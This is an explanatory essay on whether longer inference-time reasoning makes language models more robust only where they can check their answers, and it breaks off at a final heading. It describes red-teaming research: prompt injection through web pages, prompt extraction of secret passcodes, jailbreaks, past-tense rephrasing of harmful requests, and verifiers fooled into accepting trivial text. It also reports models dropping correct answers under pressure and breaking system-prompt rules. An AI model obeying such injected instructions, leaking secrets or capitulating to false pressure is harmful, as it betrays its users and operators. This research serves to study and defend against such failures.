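# Does extra reasoning make AI models more robust only when they can check their own answers?

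## The question and the terms it depends on

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. The model uses this reasoning when it writes the answer, but the company running it often hides the reasoning from the user. OpenAI's o1 series made the design popular in 2024. Generating this reasoning takes computation, so these models drew attention to *inference-time compute*, the computation used to answer one request rather than to train the model. Researchers usually measure this compute in tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time.

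More of this computation tends to raise scores on hard problems, and it may also make models harder to mislead. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two of OpenAI's reasoning models in various ways while letting them reason for increasing lengths of time. In many of the tests, the share of attacks that worked fell towards zero, although the researchers had not trained the models against those attacks. But longer reasoning did not lower the success rate of requests for harmful help, where attackers found loopholes and human graders often struggled to agree on whether a reply broke the rules.

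One explanation for the difference is that models can check some answers but not others. A model can redo a multiplication and find its mistake, but rereading a borderline request brings it no closer to a verdict that people would share. If this is right, extra reasoning makes a model more robust only on a *checkable task*, one with an agreed and practical test of whether an answer is right. It should help little on a *contested task*, where informed people disagree about the right answer and no agreed test settles it. The idea is plausible, but testing it requires defining extra reasoning, robustness and the ability to check, and being careful about the word "only".

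### Three ways to spend more computation

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues divide a reasoning model's output into a reasoning stage and a response stage. The most direct way to use more compute is to lengthen the reasoning stage. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced a crude way to control its length, called *budget forcing*. A reasoning model ends its reasoning with a special marker. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts that marker, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:", once the model reaches a set number of tokens, and the model has to answer with whatever it has so far. To lengthen the reasoning, the software suppresses the marker when the model produces it and adds the word "Wait" instead.

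That one word can be enough to make a model recheck its answer. In an example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After the added "Wait", it goes through the word again and counts three. On a set of 30 competition problems, budget forcing raised the same model's score from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gain levelled off once the software had added "Wait" six times, and suppressing the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops. Later experimenters have used different versions of the method. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) describes one that adds "Wait" a fixed number of times, whatever the resulting length, and another that keeps adding it until the working reaches an exact number of tokens.

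Commercial products control reasoning more loosely. Anthropic's *Effort*, the guide to the effort setting on its Claude models, lists five levels from low to max and calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". According to a companion page, *Steering thinking*, the model decides on each request whether to reason and how much. Budget forcing and effort levels both set a *reasoning budget* in the broad sense of a limit or setting that governs how much a model reasons. But only budget forcing fixes the length of the reasoning directly, so two experiments on "more reasoning" may have changed different things.

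A second way to use extra computation is to draw several complete answers to the same question and keep one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, describe the usual ways of choosing. A majority vote takes the most common answer. This works when a program can tell that two answers are the same, as with numbers or multiple-choice letters, and it doesn't involve checking whether any answer is correct. Alternatively, a *verifier* scores the answers. The verifier may be the model itself, another model, a program or a person. Some systems also score unfinished answers, extending the promising ones and dropping the rest. Hariri and colleagues warn that with all of these methods, more computation may not improve performance. An imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers, and a larger pool gives it more chances to do so.

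A model can also spend extra computation on checking. *Hard2Verify* (2025) measured how well models judge solutions to difficult mathematics problems, step by step, using a score that rewards both catching bad steps and passing sound ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B scored 61.46 at its low reasoning setting and 74.64 at its high one. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, combining many short checks did not bring a gain comparable to that from one long check. How well a model can check therefore depends partly on how much it reasons while checking, which makes it harder to sort tasks permanently into those a model can check and those it can't.

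### Robustness and accuracy

*Robustness* is how well a model keeps to correct or permitted behaviour when someone changes its input to mislead it. What is permitted depends on the model's *specification*, the rules for what it should do and how it should resolve conflicts. The usual measure of robustness is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which an attacker gets the behaviour it wants. Zaremba and colleagues track how that rate varies with the attacker's resources, such as the length of the attacking text or the number of tries, and with the model's inference-time compute. In their arithmetic tests, the attacker writes inside a passage that the model is told to ignore. The attack succeeds if the model replaces the right answer with 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

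Wu and colleagues instead report the share of cases in which the model resisted the attack. One of their tests concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to override the user's request. The score is the proportion of these instructions that the model ignored. A model's robustness can only be stated for a particular attack on a particular task.

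Accuracy on ordinary inputs is a separate property from robustness. The European Commission's page on *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act lists the two as distinct requirements for high-risk systems. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) shows how far they can diverge. It tested seven models on multiple-choice questions, with reasoning modes off, and followed each correct answer with a coherent argument for a wrong one. The models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers. Size was a poor predictor of robustness across model families. Llama-3.3-70B abandoned correct answers nearly twice as often as Qwen3.5-9B, which is about an eighth as large.

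A model should not hold to its first answer if that answer was wrong. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures both capitulation, when a model changes a right answer to a wrong one, and correction, when it changes a wrong answer to a right one. A program draws each picture and computes the answers to questions about it, so the researchers know which kind of change a model has made. Across ten current models, accuracy ranged from about 41% to 69%. Capitulation to a user's false assertion ranged from about 6 to 73 percentage points, after subtracting the changes that happened without an assertion. Gemini 3.8 Flash capitulated least but also corrected itself least. Grok 4.6 capitulated nearly as rarely and made far more corrections, so it responded better to challenges overall, even though Gemini's initial answers were more accurate.

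A test that only pushes models away from right answers cannot show whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models a student's correct solution to an engineering problem, along with a question that asserted the work was wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 confirmed the work in 92.5% of cases, though it solved only 86.0% of the problems itself. This may be robustness beyond accuracy, but a model that approved of everything would have scored 100%, so the figure is weak evidence without a matching test on faulty work.

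*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the confusion has harmful practical consequences. The paper distinguishes a model that drops a right answer because the user says "are you sure?" from one that drops a wrong answer because the user supplies a relevant reference note. Training models not to give up right answers often made them worse at correcting wrong ones. In the worst example, training a small Llama model to stand firm cut its unsupported reversals on a fact-checking task by 32.9 points, but also cut its justified reversals by around 50 points. Safety testing has a similar problem with *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero on harmful requests, but it is useless. A claim that extra reasoning makes a model more robust therefore needs two measurements,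 one under attack and one on inputs where the model should answer or change its answer.

### The generation-verification gap

*Self-verification* is a model judging whether its own answer is correct. To say how much that judgement is worth, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap*, the rise in average answer quality when a verifier's judgements filter or reweight a model's answers:

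$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the generator, a model that assigns each prompt $x$ a probability distribution over possible responses $y$, and $g$ is the verifier. The true quality of a response is $u(x,y)$, which in mathematics is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $J(f)$ is the average of $u$ over the prompts in the task and the responses $f$ gives to them, so on right-or-wrong questions it is accuracy. The verifier has no access to $u$, so it produces its own score, $\hat{u}_g(x,y)$, and the function $w$ turns that score into a weight of zero or more. The simplest $w$ is a filter, which gives weight 1 to responses above some threshold and 0 to the rest. $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the generator's distribution after multiplying the probability of each response by its weight and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one. When the model checks its own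 work, $g$ is the same model as $f$.

Song and colleagues illustrate the definition with a school problem that asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three of the generator's five answers are the correct $10, one is $6 and one is $8, so accuracy is 60%. The verifier correctly rejects the $6 answer, but it also rejects one of the correct answers and accepts the $8 one. Two of the three accepted answers are correct, so accuracy rises to 66.7% and the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

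The verifier in this example judged three of the five answers correctly. Its 60% accuracy only matched the generator's own success rate, yet checking still helped. The reason is clear for a single prompt, where the gap can be rewritten as $\text{Cov}(w,u)/\mathbb{E}[w]$, the covariance between weight and correctness divided by the average weight. This is positive whenever the verifier favours right answers over wrong ones, even slightly. It is zero if the verifier accepts at random or accepts everything, and negative if it favours wrong answers. It is also zero if the generator always gives the same answer, because there is nothing to choose between. The formula therefore measures whether checking adds something, which is a different condition from checking being easier than producing.

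A raw gap is hard to compare across models, because a generator that is already right 99% of the time leaves at most one point to gain. Song and colleagues therefore also define a *relative gap*, which divides the improvement on each prompt by the room that was left for improvement, and then averages over prompts:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f[w(\hat{u}_g)]}[u(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(x,y)]}{U_{\max} - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim f}[u(x,y)]}\right]$$

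$U_{\max}$ is the best possible quality, which is 1 here. In the babysitting example, the verifier recovered 6.7 of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is one sixth.

The term "generation-verification gap" also has a nearly opposite meaning. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) use it for what the verifier fails to recover, which is the chance that at least one of several answers is right minus the chance that the verifier picks a right one. In the example of Weng's wages, choosing at random among the accepted answers would leave a gap of 33.3 points by this definition. A perfect verifier would reduce this gap to zero and raise Song and colleagues' gap to its maximum of 40. The claim about robustness concerns what checking contributes, so it requires Song and colleagues' definition.

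Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, use the term more loosely, for any case in which models verify outputs better than they produce them. They sort these cases by where the advantage comes from. The *computational* gap arises in tasks such as puzzles and proofs, where finding a solution can take a long search but checking it takes only a short calculation. Whether finding is harder in general is the open P versus NP problem. The *factual* gap arises when a model can confirm a fact it may fail to recall. For example, it may not produce "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, yet still answer correctly when asked whether Paris is the capital. Answering yes or no requires choosing between a few tokens, while answering from scratch requires choosing correctly from the whole vocabulary. The *aesthetic* gap is the difference between recognising great prose and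 writing it. Models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it, but there is no objective measure of whether that preference is correct.

Moral and political questions have no obvious place in this scheme, because the formula needs a true quality $u$ and people disagree about what $u$ is on contested tasks. The gap for these tasks is undefined, rather than zero, until someone decides whose judgement counts as correct, and different choices may give different gaps for the same model and answers.

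### What "only" commits the claim to

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) states a general version of the claim, that extra computation at inference time helps only if the model produces some good answers to begin with and there is a reliable way to judge them and to decide where the computation should go. This version covers every kind of performance, and an outside verifier can do the judging. The claim about robustness is narrower, that extra reasoning makes a model harder to mislead only where the model's own checking improves its answers, meaning $\text{gap}(f,f)$ is above zero.

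The word "only" implies that self-verification is necessary for extra reasoning to make a model more robust, but not that it is sufficient. People who hold this view often seem to believe both, though different observations would count against each claim.

| | Extra reasoning makes the model more robust | Extra reasoning does not make it more robust |
|---|---|---|
| **The model's checking adds something (gap above zero)** | Fits the claim, but something else may explain the gain | Self-verification is not sufficient |
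| **The model's checking adds nothing (gap zero or below)** | Self-verification is not necessary, and "only" is false | Fits the claim, but something else may be missing |

The lower left cell matters most for the claim, but it is hard to fill. A gap of zero may only reflect a poor method of verification, since Song and colleagues got different gaps from the same model with different methods. The gap also has to be measured on the inputs under attack. The verifier reads the prompt too, so a model that is good at checking sums may lose that ability when the prompt contains an adversary's text. The upper right cell has a similar problem, because a model may be able to tell right answers from wrong ones when asked, but never do so during its own reasoning.

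The other two cells are weaker evidence than they look. The arithmetic tests of Zaremba and colleagues had checkable answers, but they also came with a clear instruction about which text to ignore. A model that grew more robust on them may have been checking its answers or following the instruction more carefully. Telling which requires cases that have a clear rule or a checkable answer, but not both.

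## The case that reasoning helps only where answers can be checked

Suppose that a model drafts an answer, checks it, and starts again whenever the check fails. Three numbers determine how often its final answer is right: the share $p$ of its drafts that are right, the rate $t$ at which its check accepts right answers, and the rate $f$ at which its check accepts wrong ones. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, use Bayes' rule to derive the accuracy of the accepted answers to a given question:

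$$\text{accuracy among accepted answers} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

If 20% of the drafts are right, and the check accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then 69% of the accepted drafts are right. This 49-point gain in accuracy is the generation-verification gap for a check that keeps or discards answers.

Each draft has odds of 1 to 4 of being right, and passing the check multiplies those odds by $t/f$, which is 9 here. Passing two checks that err independently would multiply them by 81, raising accuracy to 95%, and passing a third would raise it above 99%. A model that spends more computation on checking could therefore push an attacker's success rate towards zero. But if the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, $t/f$ is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 4, however many times the model repeats the check.

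### Attacking the check

This makes the check a good target. If an attacker raises $f$ from 0.1 to 0.9 in the example, accuracy falls back to 20%. If $f$ exceeds $t$, checking lowers accuracy. Attacking only the drafts is less effective. If an attack cuts the share of right drafts from 20% to 5% but doesn't affect the check, 32% of the accepted answers are still right.

Attackers can easily fool some real verifiers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifier errors, reports that Llama-3-70B, acting as the judge, wrongly accepted trivial text in place of a real answer 80.6% of the time on average. OpenAI's o1 did so 6.0% of the time. This fits the idea that reasoning protects a model's ability to check answers, although the two models differ in many other ways.

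Contested tasks should be the worst case. Even after someone has chosen a standard of correctness, an attacker can look for borderline requests, for which the model accepts permitted and forbidden replies at almost the same rate. More reasoning about such a request may lengthen the argument without improving the verdict.

Drawing more answers doesn't repair a weak check either. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates how often a system submits a right answer if it draws several and picks at random from those its verifier accepts. With the original numbers, the system succeeds 18% of the time with one draw, because the check throws away a tenth of the right answers. Its success rate rises to 54% with five draws and 66% with ten, but never exceeds 69%. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show that any verifier that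 sometimes accepts wrong answers imposes such a ceiling, regardless of the computing budget. They also studied programs that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests but failed more thorough ones. If submitting a faulty program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined, even if computation was free.

Repeating a check also improves accuracy only up to a limit, because the checks tend to fail on the same answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each accepted by at least six of eight model judges. If 5% of wrong answers pass every check, accuracy in the example can't exceed 83%, even if the model never rejects a right answer.

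The ceiling disappears only if $f$ is zero, as with a proof checker that accepts only valid proofs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) takes the strictest position. It argues that only things like formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games have verifiers that are accurate, need few resources and withstand a generator trained to exploit them. In its view, human raters and model judges all fail if a generator is trained against them hard enough. This may be right about training, but the claim about robustness doesn't require verifiers that good. Even a poor check, which accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, raises accuracy from 20% to 31%.

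### Checking inside the reasoning

The argument so far is about separate answers filtered by a verifier. A reasoning model instead writes one long chain, in which later attempts build on earlier ones. Stroebl and colleagues explicitly exclude the methods used to train o1 from their analysis, so applying their ceiling to a reasoning model is an extrapolation.

There is some evidence that reasoning models check their work as they go. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait". They found such phrases in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. Across their wider study of 37 models and nine benchmarks, filtering answers through a verifier helped most on mathematical and logical tasks, as we would expect if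 reasoning helps only where answers can be checked.

But the same study found that the reasoning models gained almost nothing from judging their own finished answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models have already done their checking before they answer, so another round adds little. If so, measuring the gap on finished answers will miss most of the checking that matters for robustness. Another possibility is that the models don't check very well at any stage. The better a model was at solving problems, the more likely it was to accept its own wrong answers, perhaps because they resembled its own way of reasoning. Counting phrases such as "wait" can't show which explanation is right, since a model can write them and then carry on exactly as before.

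Training gives another reason to expect reasoning to work best on checkable tasks. Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding answers that a verifier accepts. Dorner and colleagues observe that this kind of training, like resampling, has mostly succeeded where a reliable verifier exists, such as unit tests for code or known numerical answers in mathematics. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that models make worse use of extra computation if they are trained only to imitate successful searches, with no signal about correctness. So models may have learned to reason productively about the kinds of questions their trainers could grade. This explanation depends on what the trainers could check, whereas the original claim is about what the model itself can check.

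### The experiments on o1-preview and o1-mini

The main experimental support comes from Zaremba and colleagues, who tested two of the earliest reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Their mathematical tasks ranged from addition and multiplication to MATH, a benchmark of harder problems. The attacker controlled a passage that the model was told to ignore. One type of attack filled this passage with examples of questions answered the way the attacker wanted. More examples made the attack stronger, but for any given number of examples, its success rate tended to zero as the model reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning also helped against an adaptive attacker, a second language model that receives feedback on each failed attempt and tries again, up to 25 times.

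A less realistic attack requires access to the model's internals. The attacker feeds the model numerical vectors, instead of words, that are optimised to produce the wrong answer. With enough of these vectors and no limit on their size, the attack succeeded almost every time. Longer reasoning still helped in nearly all the tasks, and the model struggled most when the problem was hard and the attacker's goal was easy. We would expect this from the formula, since $p$ is low when the problem is hard.

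In some tests where the attacker wanted the model to output seven times the right answer, the attack success rate rose before it fell as the model reasoned more. A model that barely reasons may not work out the right answer, so it can't multiply it by seven and the attack fails. A low attack success rate at a low reasoning budget can therefore mean that the model couldn't do the task, not that it resisted the attack.

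Two further tests did not involve mathematics. In one, attackers tried to make the models break a rule that the researchers had chosen from OpenAI's specification because it was unambiguous. The other used factual questions that GPT-4 could not easily answer without browsing. The model received a web page containing both the answer and injected instructions to output a particular word. Longer reasoning improved robustness in both tests, and the success rate of the web-page attack fell to zero in most settings. When the researchers gave a browsing model a series of pages, with the injected text in the last one, the attack's success rate also approached zero once the model had reasoned for long enough.

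These results fit the view, though the models did not necessarily check their answers. In the web-page test, the attack succeeded only if the model produced the attacker's chosen word, so a model that ignored the injected instruction but got the fact wrong would still have counted as robust. The model needed to check whether it was obeying the right instructions.

An example of o1's reasoning on a multiplication problem supports the same conclusion. Under an attack that repeatedly demanded the answer 42, the model's reasoning first mentioned the demand and the option of complying. It then identified the demand as part of the passage it was supposed to ignore, and only afterwards multiplied 66 by 53 to get 3,498. This looks more like following a rule about what to ignore than checking 42 against the product, though it is only one example and written reasoning may not show everything that led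 to an answer.

Another example shows that getting the right answer during reasoning may not be enough to protect a model from an attack. Under an attack through optimised vectors, the model correctly solved an algebra problem, getting 259, and noted that it should ignore the attacker's text, but then gave 42 as its final answer.

### Misuse requests and the grader

Longer reasoning stopped helping when the adaptive attacker requested harmful assistance. The researchers started with prompts from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, and let the attacker rewrite them without restriction. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

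Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the requests and the grading. Many of the prompts asked for information with both harmful and harmless uses. In a summary on OpenAI's website, they describe some of this information as "not prohibited in all circumstances". An attacker could remove the harmful intent from a request, and OpenAI's policies might then permit an answer. But the automated grader compared the model's reply with the original harmful request, so it could record a successful attack even when the model had followed its rules.

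A related test shows how hard such replies are to judge. The researchers rephrased the misuse prompts in the past tense, and an attack that filled the prompt with examples then succeeded up to 25% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the original wording. More reasoning did not seem to help. One of the rephrased prompts asked how people had plagiarised academic work without detection in previous years. The model described copying without attribution and paraphrasing without citation, and ended by supporting academic integrity. The grader counted this as assistance with wrongdoing, although a teacher trying to catch plagiarism might want the same information. Zaremba and colleagues disagreed with the grader because they saw nothing illegal in the reply.

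People who think reasoning needs a checkable answer can cite this as a case where nothing could settle whether the reply was right and reasoning did not help. But the flat result does not measure the model's judgement. A model that applied OpenAI's policies perfectly would also have answered a harmless rewrite, and the grader would have counted that answer as a successful attack. More reasoning cannot lower the attack success rate when the grader penalises replies that the policies allow.

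### The same pattern in open models

Wu and colleagues repeated this kind of test on 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing to vary the length of the reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The results in this section count only the model's final response, as if its reasoning were hidden from the attacker.

To test prompt injection, the researchers placed an unrelated request inside material that the model had to work on. In one case, the model had to interpret a statute, and the text about it ended with a request to say what books are made of. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, ignored about 35% of these requests with the smallest budget and about 75% with the largest. They also tested *prompt extraction*, in which an attacker tries to make a model reveal confidential instructions, here a secret passcode. QwQ-32B's resistance rose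 from around 60% to 80%. Most of the other models also improved.

Harmful requests again gave a different result, with refusal rates barely changing with the reasoning budget. Wu and colleagues took 450 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that covers 45 categories from personal insults to malware, and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the models refused. Qwen3-8B, for example, refused about 70% of them at every budget. They say "one plausible interpretation" is that harmful requests are ambiguous.

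Wu and colleagues didn't test that interpretation, and their set-up leaves room for another. In the prompt-injection and prompt-extraction tests, the prompt spelled out the relevant rule, such as not to follow instructions in the data or not to reveal passwords. The researchers credit these rules for the improvement, saying that longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and follow them. But they sent the harmful requests without any such rule, so the models had to rely on their training. The harmful requests may have been more ambiguous, but they also came with less guidance. Separating the two explanations would require adding a clear policy to the harmful requests or removing the rules from the other tests.

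The statute example is also hard to fit into a simple division between checkable and contested tasks. Lawyers can disagree about what a statute implies, and no program can grade an interpretation as it can grade a sum. Yet extra reasoning helped models resist the injected request, because it was easy to tell whether they had answered a question about books. The view fits these results only if it requires compliance with the instructions to be checkable, rather than the quality of the whole answer.

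### Gains on value-laden policies

Even with that amendment, the word "only" is hard to defend, because some of the evidence against it comes from Zaremba and colleagues themselves. Besides their adaptive attacker, they tried a fixed set of 35 *jailbreaks*, which are prompt wordings meant to get past a model's safety training. They applied each one to 60 misuse requests and, for each request, averaged the scores of the worst 10% of replies. This measure is demanding because it approximates the results of an attacker who already knows which jailbreaks work best on each request. By this measure, robustness rose almost steadily with the amount of reasoning.

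The fixed jailbreak test and the adaptive test took their requests from the same benchmark and used its grader, so the subject matter can't explain why reasoning helped in only one of them. The adaptive attacker could change what was requested, whereas the fixed jailbreaks mostly changed how it was presented. The grader and the policy were therefore more likely to agree on what counted as a violation in the fixed jailbreak test.

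Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview violate its policies on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremist content and self-harm. They didn't know which of five levels of reasoning they were facing, and expert human judges evaluated the results. The testers continued until they had 20 successful prompts at each level. The researchers then tested each level on the 80 prompts that had worked at the other four.

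| Level of reasoning | 1 (lowest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (highest) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Share of attacks from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

An attacker needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The three middle levels are too close to rank, because with only 20 successes per level, chance could easily move each average by a fifth. The difference between the highest and lowest levels is more convincing because transferred attacks also succeeded less often at the highest level, about 15 times out of 80 compared with about 29 at the lowest.

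These testers could also adapt their approach after each failure, so adaptive attacks don't always cancel the benefit of reasoning. The flat result on rewritten requests is still more likely due to the mismatch between the automated grader and OpenAI's policies, although the human and automated attackers may also have used different tactics.

Someone could still defend "only" by arguing that the requests in these tests were clear violations. The researchers had filtered the 60 misuse prompts to keep those that broke OpenAI's policies, and a model may be able to recognise a flagrant violation even in an area where people disagree about borderline ones. This defence is reasonable, but it requires judging checkability case by case rather than by subject, and doing so before seeing whether reasoning helped. Otherwise one could classify each case as checkable or contested according to whether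 reasoning helped, and no result could count against the claim.

The data better fit a more modest claim that extra reasoning helps more when it is clear what would count as a failure. Longer reasoning often pushed attack success close to zero on arithmetic. When the task involved value-laden policies, it made skilled attackers work about twice as hard, which is useful but far from complete protection.

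The claim that self-verification explains this difference is still an inference. Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured a generation-verification gap. To do so, they would have needed to estimate $p$, $t$ and $f$ at each reasoning budget, with the attacker's text in the prompt. If self-verification explains the difference, extra reasoning should reduce attack success only where the model still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Both teams would also have needed to test high budgets directly, because Dorner and colleagues prove that when a verifier filters the answers, performance at high compute generally can't be predicted from performance at low compute.

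One study hints that models can become more robust without being good at judging their own answers. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, repeatedly pressed nine reasoning models to change their answers. Most held up significantly better than ordinary models trained to follow instructions, though misleading suggestions worked on all of them. The researchers then tried a defence that feeds a model's confidence in its answers back into the conversation. This had worked for ordinary models but failed for the reasoning models, because long reasoning had made them overconfident. Inserting random confidence values worked better. If confidence is a fair measure of how well a model can judge its own answers, the reasoning models had become more robust without being able to judge reliably when they were right. However, confidence may not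 capture that ability well, and the reasoning models differed from the ordinary ones in more than how long they reasoned.

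## The case that clear rules and familiar inputs matter more

The main alternative to the self-verification view is that reasoning makes models more robust by helping them apply rules. For this, a model needs a clear rule and an input it can interpret, but not an answer it can check. For example, a model told to ignore a passage can do so whether it is solving a sum or writing a poem.

Zaremba and colleagues come close to this explanation themselves. They list four conditions for safe behaviour under attack:

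- The model can separate the parts of its context, so that it can tell instructions from data and higher-ranking instructions from lower-ranking ones.
- There is a specification that settles what the model should allow and how it should resolve conflicts.
- The model knows the specification, either from the prompt or from training.
- The model can apply the specification to particular cases, including cases unlike those in its training, since attackers will look for these.

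The list does not include checking an answer, although checking could be part of how a model applies a specification. The researchers say their experiments address only the ability to apply one. But when o1 resisted the demand to answer 42, its reasoning began by separating the instructions from the attacker's text, so longer reasoning may also help a model tell the two apart.

They compare writing a specification to making law, and compare applying a specification to judging cases. They deliberately tested the "judge" on clear laws. If the comparison holds, more time should help a judge apply a clear law correctly, but it can't supply what a vague law leaves out.

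Vague rules cause disagreement among models acting as judges. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) asked five open models whether replies in real conversations complied with 56 rules, adapted from the principles that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that replies must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement generally fell when the researchers told all the models how to interpret the rule, for example by its wording or by its purpose.

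Judges that reason also disagree. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's full specification and had them reason about possible violations before judging each reply. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers designed the requests to force a trade-off between two values, so agreement is probably higher on everyday requests. They also didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so more reasoning might have reduced the disagreement.

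Someone also has to decide which rules are clear. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) contrasts the obligation to retain logs for 24 months, which a few lines of code can check, with the obligation to make an adequate disclosure, which requires judgement. Lawyers draw a similar distinction between rules and standards. Four models sorted obvious examples of each kind almost identically, but on 231 conditions taken from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, agreement between pairs of models fell to a kappa between 0.20 and 0.50. More detailed sorting instructions made the models agree more often but did not make them more accurate. People who think clear rules matter therefore can't rely on a model to identify them and, as with checkability, must decide which rules are clear before seeing whether reasoning helped.

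### Checking truth and checking compliance

Checking whether a response complies with a rule is different from checking whether its answer is true. For example, a model can check that a response follows a rule to reply only in English without knowing whether the answer is correct. Some models exist mainly to check compliance. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an evaluation in which a reasoning model receives several written policies at once and has to classify a text correctly under all of them. The text need not make any claim that could be true or false.

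Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, tested such an English-only rule. They put it in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and outranks the user's. After some ordinary conversation, the user asked Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT to rewrite its last reply in French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time when one exchange separated the rule from the request, and never when eight did. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the request conflicted with the rule, or whether the finished reply had broken it, it was right almost every time.

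So a model can be excellent at checking whether a reply follows the rules and still break them, because nothing makes it check. In further tests of rules about the form of a reply, Kariyappa and Suh had three models review each draft and rewrite it if it broke a rule, which cut violations by 81–99%. This is strong evidence that checking can help even where there is no true answer to find. It counts against a self-verification view limited to truth, but supports a broader one that includes compliance.

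The generation-verification gap would not measure all of this benefit. When every draft is in French, the gap is zero, but rewriting still helps because the model uses the result of the check to produce a new draft.

Models also fail before and after the point where a check would help. When a rule and a conflicting request were close together, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mostly noticed both and gave priority to the wrong one. As more conversation separated the two, its reasoning increasingly left out the rule. In another case, a user asked a model for pseudocode describing its system instructions. The model's reasoning correctly noted that the reply must not contain the secret code "noragrets", but the pseudocode it wrote included the secret code.

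### How reasoning could help without a check

Reasoning could make a model more robust in at least three ways that don't involve checking. One is working through a problem in steps, which makes a correct result more likely even if the model never checks it. Under attack, for example, o1 worked out 66 times 53 by adding 3,000, 180, 300 and 18.

Reasoning can also help a model tell instructions from data. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) treats this as a problem to solve before starting the task, by working out how the instructions relate and which has priority. A model can also use its reasoning to recall a rule, since restating an instruction from eight exchanges ago puts it next to the reply it governs.

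All three raise $p$, the share of drafts that are right, in the formula for accuracy after a check. They don't necessarily change $t$ or $f$, the rates at which the check accepts right and wrong answers. If reasoning raises $p$ from 20% to 80%, accuracy rises to 80% even if the check accepts everything. So a fall in attack success doesn't by itself show that the model verified anything.

Reasoning doesn't always help, though, even when the rule is clear and the input is ordinary. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off, on instructions that a program could check, such as "no commas." With reasoning on, five Qwen3 models followed every instruction on fewer prompts, a drop of 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. The effect varied by type of instruction. Across these models, compliance rose by 5.3 points on instructions that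 required planning, such as counting or coordinating parts of a reply, and fell by 8.5 points on those that required an exact form.

Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions after seeing these results, but the same split then appeared in all four models from a second family. Much of the drop on exact forms came from changes in the length of the final answers, and the drop shrank to about 2 points among answers of similar length. *When Thinking Fails* (2025), which covered 15 models, also found that reasoning could make models worse at following instructions.

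These tests had no attacker, so they measure instruction-following rather than robustness. Their results are still hard to explain under either view, because a ban on commas is about as clear as a rule can be and is trivial to check.

### The Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis

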